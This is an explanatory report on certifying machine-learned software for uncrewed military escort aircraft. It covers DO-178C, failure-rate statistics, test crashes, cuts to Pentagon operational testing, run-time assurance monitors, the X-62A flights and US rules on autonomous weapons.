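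For software, military authorities often accept evidence produced under the civil standard DO-178C, published in Europe as ED-12C. The standard has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Developers begin with what the aircraft must do, break this down into detailed requirements and write code for each one. They keep records so that a reviewer can trace every requirement to its code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. They must remove code that serves no requirement, because its purpose cannot be established.

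The developers then write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercise, which is called structural coverage. At level C, the tests have to run every statement. At level B, they also have to produce both outcomes of every decision, and at level A, they also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, an escort may open its weapons bay only if it has permission and its airspeed is below a limit. One test meets both conditions, and the doors should open. A second withholds permission and a third exceeds the airspeed limit, and in both the doors should stay shut. If the tests leave some code unused, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

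### Why a neural network does not fit

An escort might carry a neural network that examines infrared images and labels each aircraft as a fighter or an airliner. The program that runs the network is short. It multiplies the numbers in the image by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers. A single image can run every statement in the program, so the tests could reach full statement coverage after checking only one image.

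The network's behaviour depends almost entirely on its weights, of which there may be millions. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, set them by making small adjustments until the network labelled most of its example images correctly. A reviewer cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement or decide that one serves no purpose and should be removed. Stricter test coverage does not help much either. In a common design, each unit in the network is either on or off for a given image, and a few images may be enough to put every unit in both states. But 300 such units could have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, about 2 followed by 90 zeros, and the network may process images differently in each.

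Another problem is that nobody can write a detailed requirement for what the network must recognise. An engineer can require it to tell an airliner from a bomber at 40 kilometres, but cannot specify which patterns of pixels make an airliner. The network is trained on example images instead, and these take the place of the detailed requirement. Nobody has specified what the network should do with an image unlike any of them. In *Assured Autonomy*, a report on three workshops about autonomous systems, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) call the lack of clear and usable requirements a significant bottleneck for verification.

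A neural network can be hard to certify even if it does not keep learning in flight. Developers can freeze the weights before approval so that the network always gives the same answer to the same image. This makes tests repeatable, but it does not show how the network will respond to an image that nobody has tested.

Machine-learned software has already flown on American test aircraft. Aerospace America reports that a squadron at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida used two XQ-58s, older uncrewed jets, to practise intercepting an opponent beyond visual range. Some of the software followed scripts, and some had been trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Major Trent McMullen of the squadron said that making this software work with datalinks, older hardware and requirements not written for autonomy was harder than creating it. He also wanted to be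 able to ask the software after a mission why it had acted as it did, as instructors ask pilots.

### How many clean hours would be enough

If reviewers cannot inspect how a network works, an air force might simply fly it for a long time and count the failures. The arithmetic is discouraging. Suppose failures happen independently at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of no failure in n hours is then e^(−λn). The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

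e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 hours without a failure, an air force could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about 3 per 1,000 hours. Showing a rate below one per million hours with the same confidence would take three million hours without a failure. A fleet of 100 escorts, each flying 300 hours a year, would need a century to do this. A single failure along the way would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, or 158 years. Civil authorities want catastrophic failures on airliners to be rarer still, at about one per billion hours for each cause.

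DO-178C relies on evidence of how developers write and check software, and does not require them to measure its failure rate. Using a neural network removes much of that evidence, and flight hours cannot replace it.

A less demanding target would be practical for some failures. If an air force could accept losing one escort per 10,000 hours over empty land, it would need 30,000 hours without a loss, which the same fleet would fly in a year. It could hardly accept mistaking airliners for bombers at that rate. The hours also count only if conditions stay the same. A year of flying in the clear skies of the Mojave Desert gives little evidence of how a network will perform in cloud over the Pacific, or against an enemy trying to fool it.

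A record of safe flying counts for less once the aircraft has changed. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. An inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who assessed the aircraft's safety had assumed it was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. Engineers had added the refuelling equipment during those years. Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority in response.

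A thousand computers, each running a simulation at ten times real-time speed, would complete three million simulated hours in less than two weeks. But the result applies to the simulated aircraft and enemy, and somebody has to show that they resemble the real ones.

### New rules for AI in aircraft software

Most existing standards give little guidance on autonomy or uncertainty, as Fisher and colleagues noted in 2020. The main attempt to extend the civil method to neural networks is ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard from the industry bodies SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. Work on it began in 2019, and the committees were still revising drafts in 2025. Developers would first define the conditions in which the network must work, such as ranges, weather and types of aircraft. They would then show that the training and test images represent those conditions, check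 the trained network on images it has not seen, freeze it, and confirm that it behaves the same on the aircraft's own computer. Requirements for the data would thus serve part of the purpose that detailed requirements for code serve in DO-178C.

The method has two weaknesses for combat aircraft. The 3/n rule applies to images as well as hours, so showing fewer than one error per million images requires three million varied images without an error. An enemy also has an incentive to create conditions that the developers did not define. The committees have concentrated on networks whose weights stay fixed in service, so software that keeps learning would need further assurance.

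The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the EU's civil regulator, published its first proposed rules on AI trustworthiness in November 2025 and took comments into early 2026. They build on guidance from 2024 that sorts AI into three levels: assistance to a person, teamwork with a person, and advanced automation. The guidance gives detailed objectives for only the first two levels and does not yet cover reinforcement learning, so it would not apply to some of the software that flew at Eglin. EASA has no authority over military aircraft, but military authorities in Europe tend to follow its rules.

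In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on AI across the armed forces. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI and requires project teams to assess ethical and technical risks for as long as a system is in use. The directive establishes who must be satisfied before an AI system enters service, but not how many test images are needed or what error rate is acceptable. A team developing a British escort would still have to persuade the Military Aviation Authority that the aircraft is airworthy.

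A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 covers a separate issue, the use of AI to write software. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that developers must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and remain fully accountable for it. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software.

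These rules fit the established method quite well. Reviewers can trace AI-generated code to requirements and measure how much of it the tests cover, as they can with any other code. The likely difficulty is volume, because an AI model can produce code much faster than a person can read it. The same instruction encourages the use of AI to speed up delivery, and a reviewer under pressure to keep up may approve changes without understanding them. The instruction also requires performance benchmarks for AI that the armed forces put into operation, but a benchmark tests a sample of a network's behaviour without specifying that behaviour.

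### Accidents in the test programmes

The most serious accident to an American escort so far came from an autopilot error unrelated to any neural network, according to the published findings. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off near an airport that its maker owns in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. A joint review by the company and the Air Force found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, as General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) announced on 21 May. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president said that the autopilot was a new, high-performance design.

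An aircraft balances around its centre of gravity. If the autopilot uses the wrong position for this point, it may move the control surfaces too far or not far enough, and just after take-off there is little height to recover. General Atomics did not say in its announcement how large the error was or why earlier tests had missed it. The cause could have been a mistake in the code, a wrong figure in the data or a faulty requirement. Requirement-based tests are good at finding coding mistakes but can miss wrong data and faulty requirements, because code that correctly follows a wrong requirement passes its tests. Tests in a simulator that used the same wrong figure as the autopilot would not have revealed the fault either.

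Before the review was complete, OECD's *AI-Enabled Combat Drone Crashes During Test in California* (2026), a partly machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, described the crash as a malfunction of the AI system. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* explains that the autopilot is part of the flight autonomy, not the mission autonomy. The accident is therefore weak evidence about the dangers of learned software, but it does show that more familiar software can destroy an escort.

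Colonel Timothy Helfrich, the Air Force official in charge of the programme, said the response to the crash had vindicated its decision to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. Finding such a fault in a test is better than finding it in a war, but one crash and one repair cannot show how many faults remain, and the Air Force had little time to find out. It cleared its first escorts for production in June, about four weeks after General Atomics announced the YFQ-42A's return to flight (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*).

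Anduril's experimental uncrewed jet had a smaller setback when a nail damaged its engine during a ground run, according to press reports relayed in The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure*. The article argues that such failures are a sign of healthy development. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) had been more critical of the company's test failures. The nail damage was a ground housekeeping problem and has little bearing on the software.

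Anduril also tests in an unusual order. It said that flying semi-autonomously from the start would let it "leapfrog" parts of the testing process (Losey, 2025). Its engineers never built a stick and throttle for flying the jet from the ground. This saves work on a mode the Air Force does not intend to use, but it also means nobody can take manual control if the software malfunctions.

Helfrich's trade is easier to accept when the test aircraft has no crew. In July 2026, after a deadly crash, the Air Force decided to resume testing a new B-52 radar with a second bomber (Novelly, 2026, *Air Force will resume B-52 radar testing with second bomber*). A policy of learning from crashes would be much harder to defend for crewed aircraft like the B-52.

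### Changing the software after approval

Air forces have good reasons to update software often. An enemy may change its jamming within weeks, and a security flaw may need fixing within days. The YFQ-42A could not safely fly again until its maker changed the autopilot.

Each update also makes some of the old evidence less relevant. If 100 escorts each flew 300 hours a year and received new software every month, the fleet would fly only 2,500 hours on each version. Even with no failures, those hours would show only that the failure rate was below about one per 830 hours. Topcu and colleagues found that assurance holds only in its intended context and is never achieved permanently. They recommend continually adapting the argument for a system's safety as conditions change.

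Engineers usually avoid starting again by working out what a change can affect. They trace the altered code to its requirements, repeat the tests that depend on it, and keep the remaining evidence. This works well if the effects of a change stay within clear boundaries, which is one reason for separating flight autonomy from mission autonomy. According to an Anduril engineer quoted in Aerospace America, the company's Fury flew a set of test tasks with Shield AI's mission software in February 2026, then switched to Anduril's own and repeated them in the same sortie. If the flight autonomy can stay the same while the mission software changes, an authority might reasonably approve the two on different schedules.

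This method also fails when developers retrain a neural network. Suppose a network that identifies aircraft performs badly in cloud, so the developers retrain it. The training may alter every weight, including those that helped it to recognise airliners in a clear sky. The developers cannot tell in advance which old test results still hold, so they have to repeat all the tests. Computers can quickly repeat those that use stored images or simulated flights, but real test flights take longer.

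Flight and mission functions are not completely separate, because weapons affect both. An AIM-120 weighs about 160 kilograms, and firing one immediately changes the aircraft's weight and balance. The YFQ-42A's autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and balance in April. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) describes a test that November in which the aircraft fired an AIM-120 from its internal bay.

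The Air Force's SEEK EAGLE Office decides which weapons an aircraft may carry and release. Its director, Colonel Alec Spencer, wants to replace some of its exhaustive flight testing with detailed models and comparisons with earlier cases. Aerospace America reports that he has asked engineers to accept an 80% solution for an urgent need, instead of the 99.9% they used to seek. They describe the remaining risk, and he accepts it on behalf of the Air Force. This may save lives in a war if pilots would otherwise have to fly without a weapon they need. But comparison with earlier cases works best for aircraft with a long record, and the escorts have hardly any record.

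A sensible compromise would be to update different parts of the software at different rates. Software that keeps the aircraft in the air or releases weapons would change rarely and after thorough tests. Tactics software could change more often, as long as a simple run-time monitor kept it within safety limits.

### Cuts to the operational test office

All of this mainly concerns whether an escort is safe to fly. Operational testing assesses whether it would be useful in a war by having ordinary military crews use it under realistic conditions. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), distinguishes this from checking that a weapon meets its technical specifications. The armed services run the operational tests, and DOT&E, which Congress created in 1983, oversees them and reports to Congress, as in its *FY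 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number of posts later rose to 45. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year, and a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites a USNI News headline that put the budget cut at 80%. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, reports that the air warfare section went from 14 posts to 4, and had 6 by January 2026.

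Hegseth argued that the office duplicated other work and performed functions that the law did not require. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) notes that only 106 of the 126 posts were filled, so fewer staff were lost than the official figures suggest. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former defence officials said the cuts could get weapons into service faster but might remove a critical independent check.

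The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. The drop overstates the loss of oversight, since some programmes had finished their tests and others had merged or ended. More worryingly, staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, sometimes in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. A halted contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. Military Times reports particular gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, which includes jamming. An escort's usefulness depends heavily on whether its datalink survives jamming, which a successful missile shot at a digital target does not show.

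DOT&E gives fast-track programmes even less attention. In February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes under a procedure that lets the services skip some of the usual steps in buying weapons. DOT&E staff feared the services could use this procedure to avoid operational tests that the law otherwise requires.

Operational testing can be made faster without making it worse. According to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*, the Air Force took its uncrewed escorts to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada for an exercise lasting several days, partly to try out a quicker testing process. Giving aircraft to ordinary units early could reveal problems that a test pilot would work around. Somebody outside the programme still has to judge whether the exercise was realistic and whether the results support the programme's claims.

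That may also become harder for people outside the Pentagon. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have asked Hegseth to justify classifying test reports that used to be public, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. GAO's audit found a greater risk of undetected faults, but no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with one. Such cases are hard to find because an unrecorded fault may stay hidden until the weapon fails in use.

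## Run-time assurance: a trusted monitor over an untrusted controller

When engineers cannot prove before take-off that a neural network will always fly safely, they can use run-time assurance to block its unsafe commands during the flight. A simple program, which engineers can verify thoroughly, checks the commands of a complex one and overrides any that would break a safety limit. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) calls this the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers. Run-time assurance could also let an air force update an escort's tactics software without repeating every safety test.

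### The four parts

The complex controller flies the mission. It may be a neural network, conventional software too complicated to verify, or a human pilot. The monitor uses the aircraft's position and speed and the controller's latest command to check whether that command would break a limit. The backup controller can do only a few simple things, such as level the wings and climb, but engineers can show that it does them correctly. A switch passes on the complex controller's commands while they are safe and otherwise passes on the backup's.

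Run-time assurance goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s so that operators could upgrade control software while it was running. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which flies on newer control software and keeps a simpler version, based on the older 747's, in reserve. In 2017 the standards body ASTM International published F3269, a recommended practice for using such monitors on uncrewed aircraft, and revised it in 2021. Hobbs and Li describe the two versions as the first certification recommendations for run-time assurance. An airworthiness authority still has to decide whether a particular monitor is good enough.

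Some newer designs adjust the command instead of replacing it. If a network commands a turn that is slightly too sharp, a filter reduces it to the sharpest safe turn. Switching to the backup is more abrupt, but the backup manoeuvre is easier to verify because it is always the same.

A monitor checks the situation the aircraft is in, whereas testing before flight covers only a sample of situations. The monitor also does not depend on how the controller works. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that engineers therefore do not have to verify the monitor again when they change the controller. This would help with retrained networks, whose old test results may no longer hold. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself. If the monitor constantly overrode an escort's network, the escort might avoid collisions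 but would not finish its task.

A human override works only if somebody notices the danger and acts in time. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft saw the dive and three times ordered the student to recover, with no effect. At about the third call, an automatic system rolled the jet upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Unlike the instructor, a person supervising an uncrewed escort could send a command to the aircraft itself, but the command would have to arrive over a datalink, which an onboard monitor does not need to avoid the ground.

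### The mathematics of a safety limit

A monitor that checked only whether the aircraft was currently within its limits would often act too late. If two jets must stay 150 metres apart, they are within the limit at 151 metres, but at a closing speed of 100 metres per second they will break it a hundredth of a second later. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues therefore define a smaller safe set, containing only the states from which the aircraft can stay within the limit indefinitely.

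A control barrier function measures how much room is left before the aircraft leaves the safe set. Let x be the state, meaning the positions and velocities of the aircraft concerned, and let u be the control command. Engineers choose a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside it. The safe set is then every state for which h(x) ≥ 0. The filter accepts a command only if

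dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under that command, and engineers choose the positive constant α, which has units of one per second. The condition lets h fall quickly when h is large, more slowly as h shrinks, and not at all on the boundary. If h starts at h(0) and the condition always holds, then after t seconds h is at least h(0)e^(−αt). This bound shrinks but never reaches zero, so the aircraft stays in the safe set.

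The filter needs a model of the aircraft to calculate dh/dt. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) uses a common form, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, in which f(x) describes how the state changes without any command and g(x) describes the effect of the command. It follows that

dh/dt = ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u)

where ∇h(x) lists how steeply h changes with each part of the state. If the controller asks for a command u_des, the filter looks for the command u that satisfies the condition and makes ‖u − u_des‖², the squared difference between the two, as small as possible.

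For a simple case, suppose an escort is closing on a piloted jet in a straight line. They are d metres apart, the closing speed is v metres per second, and the escort can brake at up to 20 m/s². Braking from v to zero takes v²/(2 × 20) metres, so a suitable function is

h = d − 150 − v²/40

At 100 m/s the braking distance is 250 metres, so h reaches zero at 400 metres. If the escort brakes at a rate u, the distance falls by v each second and the closing speed falls by u, which gives dh/dt = −v + vu/20. With α = 1, the condition becomes

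u ≥ 20(1 − h/v)

At 500 metres h is 100, so the escort does not have to brake yet. At 425 metres and the same speed it must brake at 15 m/s² or more, and at 400 metres it must brake at the full 20 m/s². A larger α would let the escort come closer before the filter acted, but the escort would then have to brake more suddenly.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. The autopilot of the YFQ-42A that crashed had the wrong weight and balance, and a monitor using the same figures might have approved the same bad commands. Two limits can also conflict. If an escort is flying low beneath a fighter, the minimum height may require it to climb while the minimum separation forbids it. Engineers therefore have to define the safe set to exclude positions where no command obeys both limits, even if each may be easy to obey alone.

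### Why old data requires more distance

The example above assumes that the escort's monitor has the piloted jet's current position. If that position comes over a datalink, it is already slightly out of date. When the data are τ seconds old, the aircraft have closed by another vτ metres since the measurement, so the last reported distance must be at least

150 + v²/40 + vτ

At a closing speed of 100 m/s, this gives:

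| Age of the data | Closed since the measurement | Closed while braking | Minimum separation | Reported distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 m | 250 m | 150 m | 400 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 50 m | 250 m | 150 m | 450 m |
| 2 seconds | 200 m | 250 m | 150 m | 600 m |

A slow datalink is therefore a safety problem as well as a tactical one. Suppose engineers designed the monitor for data half a second old, but jamming delays the data by two seconds. The escort starts to brake when the reported distance is 450 metres, but the true distance is already down to 250 metres. It needs all 250 metres to stop closing, so it hits the other jet just as the closing speed reaches zero.

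If each message carries the time of measurement, the monitor can project the other aircraft's position forward. This works well while that aircraft holds its course, but a fighter pilot who has just seen a missile will manoeuvre. If the manoeuvre raises the closing speed by 10 m/s every second during a two-second gap, the aircraft close by 220 metres instead of 200, and the escort then needs 360 metres to brake from 120 m/s. The reported distance needed rises from 600 metres to 730. *Challenges in Close-Proximity Safe and Seamless Operation of Manned and Unmanned Aircraft* (Patrikar, Dantas and colleagues, 2022) describes a safety filter for civil airspace that assumes other aircraft continue in a straight line, which is more reasonable near a small airport than in combat.

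If the escort used its own cameras instead of the link, it could struggle to detect distant aircraft. Patrikar and colleagues explain that such aircraft fill only a few pixels, and image-recognition software performs poorly on objects that small. After 90 seconds without data, as in the earlier handover example, the formula would require 9.4 kilometres. An escort without a link or a good sensor of its own would need a different rule, such as moving to an altitude that the crews of piloted aircraft have agreed not to use.

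### Lives saved by automatic ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the student in Arizona, provides the best operational evidence for run-time assurance. It compares the jet's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, though the pilot can override it. The complex controller here is the pilot rather than a neural network. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, and Hobbs and Li gave the same total in 2023. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground had caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

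Counting such saves takes some judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counted three saves in F-22s, while Lockheed Martin counted one. In one of the disputed cases, the system sounded a warning and the pilot, who had been disoriented, recovered the aircraft without further help. That pilot might not have crashed without the warning, so this save is much easier to dispute than that of the unconscious student.

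According to Hobbs and Li, the designers gave the system three priorities, in order: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The system therefore waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. An escort's monitor would face a similar trade-off, because acting too early could turn the aircraft away from its task unnecessarily.

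The F-16 carries a map of the ground, which does not move, but another aircraft can change course at any moment. Lockheed Martin has also developed a version that avoids other aircraft and, with the US government, combined it with the ground-avoidance system in a single program. The ground-avoidance system is still being added to older jets. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reported in September 2026 that the US Navy would begin installing it on its Super Hornets and on the Growler, a jamming aircraft based on the same design.

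### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The main public evidence on learned controllers in a full-sized fighter comes from the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School. In December 2022, developers working for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) loaded machine-learning software into the aircraft and flew it several times over a few days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports 21 test flights up to September 2023 and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software.

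In the last month of that period, the software flew practice dogfights against a piloted F-16. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at a reported 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they could have collided in little more than a second.

Safety pilots were on board and could disconnect the software at any time. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that they never had to do so during the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that they did not have to take over in the preparatory flights either. It puts the number of flights before the dogfights at 21, so the total number of flights may have been higher than DefenseScoop's figure.

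A count of human interventions leaves out the X-62A's automatic safety trips, which monitor values such as speed, roll rate and the load on the airframe, and return control to the safety pilot if the experimental software exceeds a limit. The Air Force did not say in its announcement how often this happened, so a flight with no human intervention could have had no automatic trips or several. It would be useful to know how many there were and what caused them.

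The trips also made the work faster. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) said the team could update the software and fly it again within hours without running into airworthiness problems. This speed is the practical advantage air forces want from run-time assurance. The limits mattered because the software had first learned to win in simulations that had no rules against overloading the airframe. The team added those rules before the live flights.

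The two jets also exchanged data throughout the dogfight, according to TWZ's *Making Sure Wingman Drones Don’t Hit Their Crewed Companions Still A Challenge* (2025). An enemy would not share its position, so the test gives limited evidence about real combat. The test is more informative about a piloted fighter and its own escort, because the fighter would normally share its position with the escort while the datalink works.

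Other learned controllers have flown since. In May and June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing tested one called Centaur on a Gripen E fighter. It flew the jet through simulated long-range combat and signalled to the safety pilot on board when to fire. Bolt Flight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests* describes X-62A flights in which Lockheed Martin's software flew the aircraft in missile-evasion tests. Both aircraft had a crew who could take over, unlike the uncrewed XQ-58s that had flown practice interceptions at Eglin with partly learned software.

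### A hazard analysis of a learned wingman

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* applies STPA, which looks for unsafe orders and information, to a proposed flight test. A neural network would fly a wingman into formation behind a piloted aircraft. A filter would prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside the test range, a second monitor would disconnect the software if the wingman exceeded its flight limits, and a safety pilot would be ready to take over.

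Many of the resulting requirements concern data. The lead aircraft must check that each value in its position report is reasonable before sending the report, and the wingman must check each value again. All the values must also come from the same instant. Otherwise the wingman could combine the leader's current position with its speed from before a turn and predict the wrong path.

When the crew switches the software on, the control panel also has to check the wingman's starting position before the filter takes over. If the wingman is already too close to the leader or to the edge of the range, no command can keep it within its limits.

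The filter would not keep the aircraft out of the leader's jet wash, the turbulent air behind its engine. The network would learn to avoid it, but the safety pilot would have to decide whether to intervene. If the filter failed, control would pass automatically to the same pilot. An operational escort has nobody on board to do either job. The analysis also covered only two aircraft in formation, in daylight and good weather, with no enemy, so an escort meant for war would need a much broader analysis.

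### Keeping escorts clear of crewed aircraft

In 2025 Colonel Derek Brannon, who led long-term planning for US Marine Corps aviation, said the Marines still had a lot to learn about flying an escort beside an F-35 and "not hitting each other". TWZ notes that most existing collision-avoidance systems are for controlled airspace, where aircraft move more predictably than in combat.

Joint flights of piloted fighters and uncrewed American escorts in 2026 show that crews and software can fly together under test conditions, but there have been too few flights to establish how often collisions would happen over years of service.

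The separation formula suggests that the danger is greatest when an escort closes quickly. An escort joining a formation at a closing speed of 10 m/s needs less than 3 metres to brake and covers only 20 metres in two seconds. Even with data that old, a reported distance of about 173 metres would be enough. An air force could therefore make routine flying much safer by limiting the closing speed. That is harder in a fight, when the pilot may turn sharply towards the escort without warning. Commanders can also keep the escorts several kilometres away for most of a mission, but they have to bring them closer to share a runway or a refuelling aircraft.

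### Why a simple monitor cannot judge a target

A monitor can enforce a separation limit because sensors can measure distance and a simple manoeuvre can increase it. No sensor can measure whether an aircraft is a lawful target, because that depends on what it is, who is using it and for what purpose. Software could estimate this from radar, infrared images and flight paths, but a program that did it well would probably be about as complex as the controller it was supposed to check. Proportionality is harder still to assess, because the military advantage of an attack depends on the rest of the battle.

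A monitor can block many unlawful attacks without recognising every lawful target. For example, an escort's weapons could be fitted with an interlock, a device that prevents an action until certain conditions hold. It could prevent release outside a set area, without a recent authorisation from a person, or with a friendly aircraft in the line of fire. These conditions are fairly easy to check, and the backup action is to keep the weapon on board. According to a Pentagon programme update quoted by DefenseScoop, the X-62A team trained and tested its software to respect weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. An independent interlock would give stronger assurance, because it would still work if the software had learned these rules badly.

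Commanders could also limit the escort to certain classes of target, such as bombers or cruise missiles, but something then has to classify the target. If a neural network does this, the interlock inherits its errors. A rule based on speed and altitude would be easier to verify, but airliners and bombers can fly at the same speed and altitude.

Interlocks also depend on the same information as the rest of the system. Suppose an airliner with a broken transponder strays into an approved area, and a pilot mistakes it for a bomber and authorises an attack. The interlock would allow the shot because the location is permitted, the authorisation is recent and no friendly aircraft is in the way.

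An interlock that protected aircraft with a friendly IFF label might not have stopped the cruiser Gettysburg from firing by mistake, because the IFF was faulty. A rule against firing along the jets' return route might have stopped it, but would also have protected an anti-ship missile on the same path. Holding fire is usually safer for whoever is in the other aircraft, but the people the weapon is there to defend may die as a result. Somebody has to decide in advance which of these risks is more acceptable, and a person still has to judge the attacks that the interlock allows.

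## Which of these aircraft count as autonomous weapons

An air force can require a person to decide on every attack or leave some of those decisions to software. The US Department of Defense set its policy on this choice in Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and replaced it with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive classifies weapons by whether a person or software selects the target, regardless of how well the aircraft flies itself. A highly automated escort can therefore face fewer restrictions than a much simpler weapon that selects its own targets.

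### The categories of Directive 3000.09

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects its own targets, but a person can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a warship, works this way when its crew sets it to automatic.

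Semi-autonomous weapon systems are intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Their software can still detect, track and identify possible targets, show them to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and guide the weapon. A missile such as the AIM-120, which finds its target with its own radar after launch, is semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make the radar likely to detect only the chosen target when it switches on.

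The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify what level is appropriate. A commander might exercise such judgement before take-off, by choosing the area, the time limit and the kind of target. The phrase "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, does not appear in the directive, although many people believe it requires one. The directive bans no category of weapon outright, so senior officials may approve one that selects its own targets without supervision. The Air Force emphasised human oversight of the YFQ-44A's first missile shot, but the directive does not require a person to approve every shot.

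### The senior review and its exceptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve fielding.

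These officials must verify that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or ask for instructions. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they need test results from realistic conditions, including an enemy's countermeasures, and proof that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Much of that evidence should come from operational testing overseen by DOT&E's reduced staff.

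Fielding means operational use, which excludes tests, exercises and experiments. The Air Force could therefore let an escort choose its own targets in an exercise before officials give the second approval.

Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously
- supervised weapons that fire only at equipment ("materiel"), such as incoming missiles, to defend bases or vehicles with people on board against attacks that are time-critical or involve too many weapons for people to handle one by one
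- supervised weapons that fire only at materiel to defend uncrewed vehicles
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver removes only the two approvals, so the armed services still have to test the weapon, design it for appropriate human judgement and have lawyers review it. The US Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the defense secretary to tell the defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The section also adds legal reviews to the reports Congress receives on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

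Congress gets no such notice when officials decide that a weapon is exempt, although under the directive they should document the decision. A Senate draft also included a repository of incidents, but section 1061 does not create one. A repository could help officials reviewing one escort learn that another aircraft with the same software had misidentified a target.

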